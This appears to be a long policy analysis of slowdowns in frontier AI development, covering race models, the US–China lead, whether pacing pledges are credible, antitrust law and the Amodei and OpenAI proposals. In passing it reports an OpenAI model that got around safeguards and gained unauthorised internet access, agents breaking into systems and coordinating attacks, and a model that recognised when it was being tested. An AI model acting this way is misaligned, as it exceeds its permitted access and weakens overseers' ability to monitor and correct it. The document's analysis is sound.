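Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a delay, the firm can speed up and build a larger lead before they respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The conclusions differ largely because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while firms in the newer one can keep responding to each other. Today's developers can also keep responding to their rivals, so their situation is closer to the newer model, although a final race to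 build one decisive system would be more like the older one.

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level directly, but real developers have to spend resources on it. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes competitors that divide their resources between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster, so spending more on safety leaves less for performance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in its review of race models, cites a 2023 study by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager of how the price of compute and subsidies for safety affect such races. A subsidy could let a careful developer spend more on safety without falling behind, but it could also free up money that developers then spend on performance.

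Figures from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* give a rough idea of the size of this tax. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so halving a developer's compute would set it back a little over three months, and moving a fifth of its compute to safety would set it back about one month. One month is a small part of a 13-month lead over Chinese laboratories, but it could be a third of a lead over another American company.

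*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the most pessimistic account: fear of coming second makes both sides race, however large the catastrophe might be. A catastrophe harms both sides whoever causes it, so it cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can lower the chance of disaster by holding back. The two models therefore differ on whether a competitor's restraint changes its own prospects.

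*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's most recent move. A developer that gives up its lead could therefore come under more pressure to cut corners later, although rivals might also copy its restraint. Executives have more at stake than the participants did, but a similar pattern has occurred in industry. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

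### When losing the lead costs more than the delay saves

Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if a careful developer leads at a critical moment and 20% if its only rival does. If the careful developer doesn't delay, the rival has a 20% chance of leading, so the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

A delay lets the careful developer cut its own risk to 6%, but makes the rival more likely to lead. If the rival's chance of leading becomes q, the total risk is

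(1 − q) × 6% + q × 20% = 6% + 14q%.

This is below 12% only if q is below 6/14, or about 43%, so the rival's chance of leading can more than double before the delay increases the total risk. At 30%, the total risk falls to 10.2%, but at 60% it rises to 14.4%.

The effect of a six-week delay on q, the rival's chance of leading, depends on the gap between the developers. Suppose the careful developer is equally likely to be anywhere from one month behind to four months ahead, which gives the rival its original 20% chance. The delay would raise that chance to 48% and slightly raise the total risk, to 12.7%. If the range were twice as wide, from two months behind to eight months ahead, the rival's chance would rise only to 34% and the total risk would fall to 10.7%.

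The result also depends on how much safer the delay makes the careful developer and how dangerous the rival is.

| Change to the example | Total risk without a delay | Delay helps if the rival's chance of leading stays below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 43% |
| Delay cuts the careful developer's risk only to 9% | 12% | 27% |
| Rival's risk is 40% | 16% | 29% |
| Rival's risk is 10% | 10% | 100% |
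| Rival's risk falls to 18% because it adopts the careful developer's safety work | 12% | 50% |

If the rival is equally careful, the delay helps no matter how likely the rival is to take the lead. The assumption that only the leader matters may also be wrong, since agents from four different developers broke into real systems in 2026. If each developer's models could independently cause a disaster, no matter who was ahead, the total risk would be 28% without the delay and about 25% with it. Losing the lead would then be a commercial problem but would not cancel the safety gain.

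### American rivals

A six-week delay is most likely to change who leads among American companies, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than a few months apart. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, he wrote that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company has an interest in showing that it gave up a lot by being cautious.

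Whether that loss made the public less safe depends on how careful the company that benefited was. Amodei has long defended Anthropic's position near the front by arguing that a careful leader makes other companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes how job candidates chose Anthropic for some responsible practice and told the companies they turned down why. Those companies then became more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

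That concession is a reason to slow down, because if Anthropic's lead pushes others to hurry, a slower Anthropic should reduce the pressure. In the invented example, the rival's risk might then fall. thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the careful developer's risk is closer to its rival's than Anthropic believes, so losing the lead would matter less. He also points out that Amodei thinks a company can influence others from second place.

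Rivals may use a slowdown to get ahead. Altman has said he agrees with Amodei, which is some evidence against that, but a statement of support is easy to make. The case for a delay is weakest if the nearest rival is known to have much worse safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders have said they do not know how their rivals' standards compare with their own.

### China

Amodei wants to slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that he would consider Chinese projects overtaking American ones a serious national security risk. He therefore wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model).

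Most estimates put the American lead over China at well over six weeks. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese models as several months or more behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk's author adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. On the seven-month estimate, a six-week delay by every American developer would leave a lead of between five and six months, even if China did not slow down.

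China might slow down too, because some of its progress depends on American models. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers learn from the outputs of new American models (distillation), use methods that others have already tested, and buy training materials a few months later at much lower prices. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation alone takes about 6.5 months off what would otherwise be a 13-month American lead. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects direct limits on American compute or on the use of AI in research to shorten the lead, but probably not to end it.

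Two details weaken this reply. Chinese companies seem to have learned most from American models in agentic coding, where they are also closest to the frontier, and coding matters greatly for both cyberattacks and AI research. They could also learn less in future. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims that new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections last, China will have less to copy and further to catch up, but an American slowdown will also slow it less.

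The "year or two" that Amodei hoped for, however, is longer than most estimates of the current gap. By the reasoning about leads above, the United States could not delay the world frontier that long by itself unless Chinese progress also slowed. Anthropic has described a scenario in which the country could, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*. In it, the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months if the US government closes the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracks down on distillation. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and Anthropic campaigns for those measures.

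The danger of a Chinese lead also needs an argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. A Chinese lead could still be dangerous, but people who reject any slowdown because of China should say how much more dangerous they expect Chinese leadership to be, just as the example needed a figure for the rival's risk.

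An agreement would remove much of the problem, but in September neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed to want one. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### A jump after the pause

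A developer may resume from a pause with more chips, money and research results, and so advance faster than usual. In the worst case, it reaches the same capability on the same date as it would have without the pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model excludes this possibility because it sets a maximum speed that a firm cannot exceed after a pause to make up lost ground.

A developer that pauses training for six weeks cannot save the unused chip-hours for its next run. But new chips that arrive during the pause could make a January run larger than the November run would have been, and methods discovered in small experiments could make it more efficient.

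Safety work done during a pause is still useful if capability jumps afterward. A locked-down computing cluster protects a more capable model as well as a less capable one. But a jump undermines the reason *Against racing to AGI* gives for slowing down, because models pass through the intermediate levels of capability faster and researchers have less time to study each one. A developer can reduce this effect by limiting the size of the next step as well as postponing it. Mathur reports that Anthropic is assessing the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how easily it can monitor the resulting models, before using those advances in training. This could prevent the advances made during a pause from all going into the next model at once, though Anthropic has not announced a limit on the size of the training run.

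### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

Amodei said he rejected earlier calls to slow down because researchers cannot study a failure that no existing model is capable of. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes one such call, a widely signed open letter from 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought models of that period were too weak to act as coherent agents or to deceive people in significant ways, and wrote that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

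He now considers current models a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and the events of 2026 support that view. Researchers do not need a stronger model to study why agents ignore the limits of a task or coordinate an attack on another company. They can keep studying existing models while a new pretraining run is delayed, and Anthropic exempts safety research from its fourteen-day rule.

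The objection is still partly right about failures that may appear only in later models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a method that detects deception in a model that rarely recognises tests might not work on one that often does. But the same reasoning could justify building every new model, since the next one will always be more informative. If a developer has not yet solved known problems in its current models, a stronger model gives it more to study but also adds risks that it has to contain.

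### Whether six weeks is too short

Tech Trenches objects that the six-week delay is short compared with the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos, and that Anthropic kept shipping products throughout. Six weeks is also short compared with the year or two that Amodei aims to gain. Anthropic could use the time to fix particular security faults, move work into protected clusters and improve its training data, but nobody has shown that six weeks would make much difference to solving alignment.

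Shorter delays also put less of a lead at risk. In the example, a delay that lowered the careful developer's risk by only one percentage point was still worthwhile if the rival's chance of leading rose by less than seven points. Six weeks spent securing a model's weights against theft could meet that test, because a thief would have the model without any of its developer's restraint. If safety work only continued as usual during those six weeks, the delay would not reduce the risk, and any increase in the rival's chance of leading would be a loss.

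## What makes a promise to slow down believable

A slowdown can reassure the public, or persuade rivals to slow down too, only if people believe in it. When a company announces one, outsiders need to find out whether the company has slowed down, whether it will keep to the slower pace, and whether it did so for safety.

Whether a company slows down, whether it does so for safety, and whether the slowdown will last are separate questions. A company whose new data centre opens late does slow down, but not for safety, and it will speed up again when the building is ready. Another may sincerely slow down for safety, then change its mind when a rival releases a better model. A company's leaders may also announce a pause in good faith while its researchers continue much the same training under a different project name.

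A company's motive for slowing down matters less to the risk than the delay itself, since six weeks hold a model back equally whether the cause is late construction or principle. But the motive helps predict whether the company will spend the time on safety and what it will do when slowing down becomes more expensive. Anthropic has not promised to keep its current measures. Amodei presented them in November as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

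### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Careful and reckless developers can both say that they will slow down, so saying it should do little to persuade a listener. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which side they will take. But a developer gains if its rivals slow down and it does not, which gives it a reason to lie. Alberto reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September proposal. They gave up little by supporting it, although Altman also committed OpenAI to letting in outside evaluators.

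In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can be more informative than words. In his example, employers cannot observe job applicants' ability, but abler people find it easier to get a degree. If getting a degree is so hard for less able people that the higher wage graduates earn isn't worth it to them, only abler people will get one. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful.

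A delay works the same way if it costs a careful developer less than an indifferent one. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to any developer, through contracts with cautious customers and goodwill from governments. A six-week delay costs the careful developer $600 million, because it wanted to spend much of that time on security anyway, but costs the indifferent one $1.5 billion. Only the careful developer will delay, so outsiders can infer from a delay that the developer is careful. If the reputation were worth $2 billion, both would delay and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. Even an expensive delay is therefore evidence of care only if it would cost an indifferent developer more than the reputation is worth.

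### Paying now or tying one's hands

A signal of this kind shows what a developer wants today, but not whether it will still slow down next year. That is a problem of commitment, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to believe it will fight.

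In a 1997 paper on foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions credible. The first, sinking costs, means taking an immediate loss that it cannot recover, for example by moving troops to a border. The second, tying hands, means arranging to suffer a loss later only if it backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

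A completed delay is a sunk cost. It is some evidence that the developer cared about safety at the time, but once the six weeks are over, the developer has the same reasons to race as before. Tying its hands changes those reasons, because the developer is penalized only if it breaks its word. The drawback is that the developer can't easily change course. In Fearon's model, leaders who tied their hands did better on average but ran a higher risk of war, because the penalty for backing down was so large. A developer could likewise be bound to a pause while a careless rival took the lead.

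Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They added instalment costs, which the sender commits to pay in future, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can earn back.

Anthropic's measures of November 2026 include several of these kinds of cost. The six-week delay is a sunk cost once it has happened. The recurring 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research is an instalment cost. The 18,000 security fixes are a reducible cost because they also serve the business, so they are the weakest evidence of restraint. None of the measures ties Anthropic's hands much, because it can end them with no penalty except embarrassment.

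Imbrie and colleagues treated Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until another company had released a comparable product as a costly signal of restraint. They thought the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 also signalled concern for safety, but was overshadowed by the earlier release of ChatGPT, which had pushed rivals to hurry. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious interest in a comparison that favoured Anthropic. The GPT-4 example also shows that outsiders judge a signal alongside everything else the company does, so a developer that delays one model while releasing others quickly will persuade few people.

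### The chance of getting caught

Suppose a company would gain G by secretly breaking its promise, outsiders would detect the breach with probability p, and detection would cost the company L. Compared with keeping the promise, breaking it is worth G − pL on average. Self-interest will therefore make the company keep its word only if

pL > G, which rearranges to L > G/p.

If a secret training run is worth $2 billion, the loss from being caught must exceed $20 billion to deter it when the chance of detection is 10%, but only $2.5 billion when the chance is 80%. Better detection can replace most of the penalty. The chance of detection can also grow as the run continues. If outsiders had an independent 10% chance of noticing the run each week, they would have a 47% chance of noticing it within six weeks, and the loss would have to exceed about $4.3 billion.

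The additional loss needed to deter cheating would be smaller if a company that was caught had to delete the secretly trained model and so lost the $2 billion gain. It would then need to exceed $18 billion at a 10% chance of detection and $0.5 billion at 80%.

False alarms make large penalties harder to justify. If outsiders wrongly accuse an honest company with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f)L > G. With 10% detection and 5% false alarms, the loss must exceed $40 billion. An honest company would then expect to lose $2 billion to false accusations, as much as it could gain by cheating, and could reasonably refuse to sign. With 80% detection and the same rate of false alarms, a loss of about $2.7 billion would be enough, and an honest company would expect to lose about $130 million.

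The size of the loss depends on who imposes it. For a company worth $1 trillion, a $20 billion loss is a 2% fall in the share price. But shareholders may not punish a company for secretly getting ahead, and some would be pleased. Customers, employees and courts are more likely to impose the loss. No later penalty would deter a company that expected the secret model to make it too powerful to punish, because G would then be larger than anything it could lose. Outsiders would have to prevent such a company from breaking its promise in the first place.

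### Five tests

The theory suggests five things to look for in an announced slowdown:

1. The company fixed the trigger in advance, so it could not choose a convenient moment to be cautious.
2. It gave up something it would otherwise have had.
3. It did something that outsiders can observe.
4. Someone else has a say in when the slowdown ends.
5. The company loses something if it breaks the promise.

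A real sacrifice is the best evidence of a company's motive, and an act that outsiders can observe is the best evidence that it slowed down. The other three tests mostly concern whether the slowdown will last. A company can fail all five and still be telling the truth, but outsiders would then have no evidence except its word.

Developers have for some time stated in advance what they will do if their models reach a certain capability. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses these if-then commitments, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example. A model that reaches the High capability level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical must also have them during development. However, OpenAI defined the levels, runs the tests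 and can revise the framework.

Karnofsky accepts that many such commitments are vague and preliminary. He compares them to an early version of a product, released to find its faults, and thinks that waiting for rigorous rules could take decades. This is a good reason to let companies revise their commitments, but outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that a company may rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. One compromise would be to let a company tighten a commitment immediately but loosen it only after a notice period or with an outsider's consent.

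Anthropic's six-week delay does poorly on these tests. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, and the company had announced no trigger that required it. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to extend the delay, and it has named no penalty for starting early. OpenAI paused training in September after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz reported. The incident makes OpenAI's motive easier to believe, but the company had not said beforehand that such an event would stop its training.

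### Chip shortages, share sales and pledges that depend on rivals

A company that announces a pause while it is short of chips does slow down, but it gives up little or nothing, and a company indifferent to safety would do the same. The pause meets the fourth test because the company cannot decide when its chips will arrive, even though their arrival has nothing to do with safety. The company could make the pause informative by leaving some of its existing chips idle, or by promising not to use the next delivery for frontier training until an outside assessor agrees that its safeguards are ready.

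A pause before a share sale is harder to judge. Investors might pay more for a company that appears responsible, or that implies its technology is frighteningly powerful. Alberto mentions one reading of Amodei's September essay, that it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market debut. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, suggested in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that companies sometimes act cautiously before a listing for a more ordinary reason: they are unsure of the market's support.

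The dates only partly fit this reading. The essay came before the sale, but Anthropic announced the training delay on November 30, eleven days after a debut that raised $81 billion, so the announcement could not have increased those proceeds. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, WPXI reported. If the delay caused the rise, it may have cost shareholders nothing, and an indifferent company would have had reason to copy it. But the essay also included Amodei's account of using Claude to replace outside software. Mynavi News reported that this account attracted attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day's trading.

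Listing on a stock exchange can also make a company's statements more believable, because a listed company that misleads investors about something important, such as when it will train its next product, risks lawsuits and action by regulators. A listing therefore gives a company a stronger reason to be truthful about whether it slowed down, although it also makes it harder to tell why. The legal risk deters false statements of fact much more than changes of plan.

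The third hard case is a pledge to slow down only if every rival does. It is attractive because no signer has to fall behind. If all the other developers sign and each can check the others, the pledge removes the main reason for racing. But a company that expects one rival to refuse can sign without expecting to slow down, and still take credit for its caution. Unanimity is unlikely even when no rival is certain to refuse. If five other developers each had an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five would join would be only about 33%.

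Google's pace of releases is a reason to expect this problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18. A conditional pledge would be more believable if it took effect once most frontier developers had joined, specified what evidence would count as joining, and required each signatory to do something in the meantime. For example, each signatory could admit outside evaluators immediately and slow its training only when enough others had agreed. It would then take on some of the burden before knowing whether the others would join.

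### Agreements between developers and antitrust law

Developers could turn matching pledges into a contract, but American law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. A safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as illegal without examining its effects.

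The wording of a pacing agreement could decide how a court treats it. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to collectively slow capability development with a promise to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research agreement is much safer legally, but it doesn't commit any company to slowing down.

Antitrust experts disagree about how serious an obstacle the law is. Bergmayer thinks the companies created their own antitrust problem by talking about a slowdown, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks the law protects them as ancillary restraints, which are limits that serve a larger legitimate collaboration.

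Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An agreement on AI safety would need to set a minimum that any company could exceed, or it might stop a careful developer from doing more.

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow government waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley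 and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

Officials have been sceptical about an antitrust exemption but open to cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, as offering to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Both may be right about companies that share details of an attack or a model's weakness, which resembles the cybersecurity information sharing that the authorities approved in 2014. Agreements about release dates and the pace of development are much closer to what the law forbids, though each company remains free to slow its own models.

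Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July and withdrew one from 1987 the following month (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter gives limited protection because the department can change its mind and private parties can still sue. The official guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have helped, but the authorities withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

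AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. They claim that the companies made the agreement in public, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the suit describes possible harm to paying subscribers. Public statements of support don't bind a company, so they give a rival little reason to slow down, yet the plaintiffs present them as evidence of a deal.

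Rewording a joint slowdown agreement would not resolve its conflict with antitrust law. A price-fixing cartel holds together only if its members can detect and punish cheating. A joint slowdown needs the same arrangements, so the more believable the companies make it, the more it resembles a cartel. A law that set the pace would avoid this problem because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

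### Employees and the White House Accord

Employees can make a promise more believable because they can see things that outsiders cannot, such as whether a training run has stopped. A letter from AI company employees, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, does not bind their employers, but staff who have publicly supported a slower pace are more likely to object if their company breaks its word. Their objections make a broken promise more likely to be discovered and more damaging to the company, partly because skilled researchers who resign are expensive to replace. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had already resigned in September over the danger he saw in AI. However, many employees own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to keep quiet, and secrecy agreements may limit what they can reveal.

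President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company, but it creates no legal duty. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could make broken promises easier to detect. But none of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI, and a company that ignored them would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Since Trump has rejected a slowdown, he seems unlikely to punish a company for moving too fast.

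### Amodei's proposed law and OpenAI's thresholds

On November 30, Amodei set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and all frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

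Amodei prefers this last measure to a cap on computing power. Diario TI reports that he gave no figures for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. He also argued that self-regulation is not enough because one noncompliant company could endanger the public. In his plan, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed it could still be sued for negligence.

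Hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people. Society could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the model.

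OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives the logarithm of the values that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
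| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major new abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5, which means its uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to a choice among 2.5 equally likely continuations. A value of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

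Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to cross a shared limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This would give a slowdown a trigger and an end that do not depend on a company's discretion, which Anthropic's delay lacks. NDTV Profit reported that Altman called the broader plan a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

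Developers use different test data, so 0.76 at OpenAI may not be equivalent to 0.76 elsewhere. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay above the limit while its agents became much more powerful. Pachocki acknowledged both weaknesses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI calculated its figures from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

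The proposals do better on the five tests than Anthropic's own delay, but leave important parts undecided.

| Test | Anthropic's delay | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in advance | None | Capability thresholds, without figures | Perplexity and other tests, without agreed limits |
| Real cost | Claimed by Anthropic | Shared by all frontier developers | Shared by developers that take part |
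| Observable act | Little that outsiders can check | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators | Published figures that outsiders cannot yet check |
| End not decided by the firm alone | No | Regulator decides | Not settled |
| Penalty for breach | None announced | Regulator can block a model | Not settled |

The last two entries for OpenAI are unsettled because OpenAI did not explain who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. If companies enforce them by agreement, they will face the antitrust problem again. The two plans might work better together, with a regulator setting and enforcing thresholds based on measurements that developers have learned to compare. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard of measurement.

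### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The most common objection to these proposals is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies, which compete with Cohere, should not write the rules.

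Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, which answers part of this objection because a small company would avoid the cost of compliance. It would still face that cost once it became good enough to threaten the leaders. A waiting period could also favour whoever is ahead when the law takes effect, because rivals could not use their best models to catch up quickly. However, the leaders probably gain most from using their own models in research, so the rule could hold them back more.

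Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warned that a mild federal standard could block stricter state laws and make existing practice look respectable. It cites Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and relied on optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. Amodei's November essay opposes broad limits on state laws. But Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, and it quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight. Legislators should therefore give more weight to the bills a company supports than to its chief executive's essays.

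Some critics think even the essay asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under a ban, the companies would have no say in when the slowdown ended. But secret development would also be more valuable to anyone who broke the ban, so by the condition above, it would need better detection or heavier penalties than a 90-day delay would.

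Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. But Amodei had asked for limits on that power in an earlier essay. Under his proposal, officials could block a model only over four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others), and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

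A regulator that can stop a training run can also harm a company that has offended the government, or approve a dangerous model from one that has pleased it. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make both abuses harder. They would also slow down decisions about a technology that changes within months, and an appeal might prolong a mistake by keeping a safe model blocked or a dangerous one in use.

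A regulator also needs information that the companies hold. thezvi doubts that any reporting requirement can prevent a determined company from complying only on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping its own separate policy. A fine or a blocked release increases the loss from breaking a promise. But if regulators learn only what the company chooses to report, they remain unlikely to detect a broken promise, and penalties would need to be as large as the $20 billion in the earlier example to make compliance more profitable.

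## Slowdowns promised and carried out, 2022 to 2026

Since 2023, developers have promised to slow down or add safeguards if their models become too dangerous, usually with no penalty for breaking the promise. They have also slowed down several times, often when no promise required it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The policy divides models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that an ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. If Anthropic could not immediately provide adequate protection for an ASL-3 model, it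 had to weaken the model or postpone its release. It also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic itself defined the levels, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy.

Anthropic dropped one of its original commitments before it could delay anything. The company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would show a model was getting close. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without those detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but had not flagged it in the main list of versions.

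Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the main pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that nobody could yet specify every danger threshold in advance. Under the new version, Anthropic publishes roadmaps of planned safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

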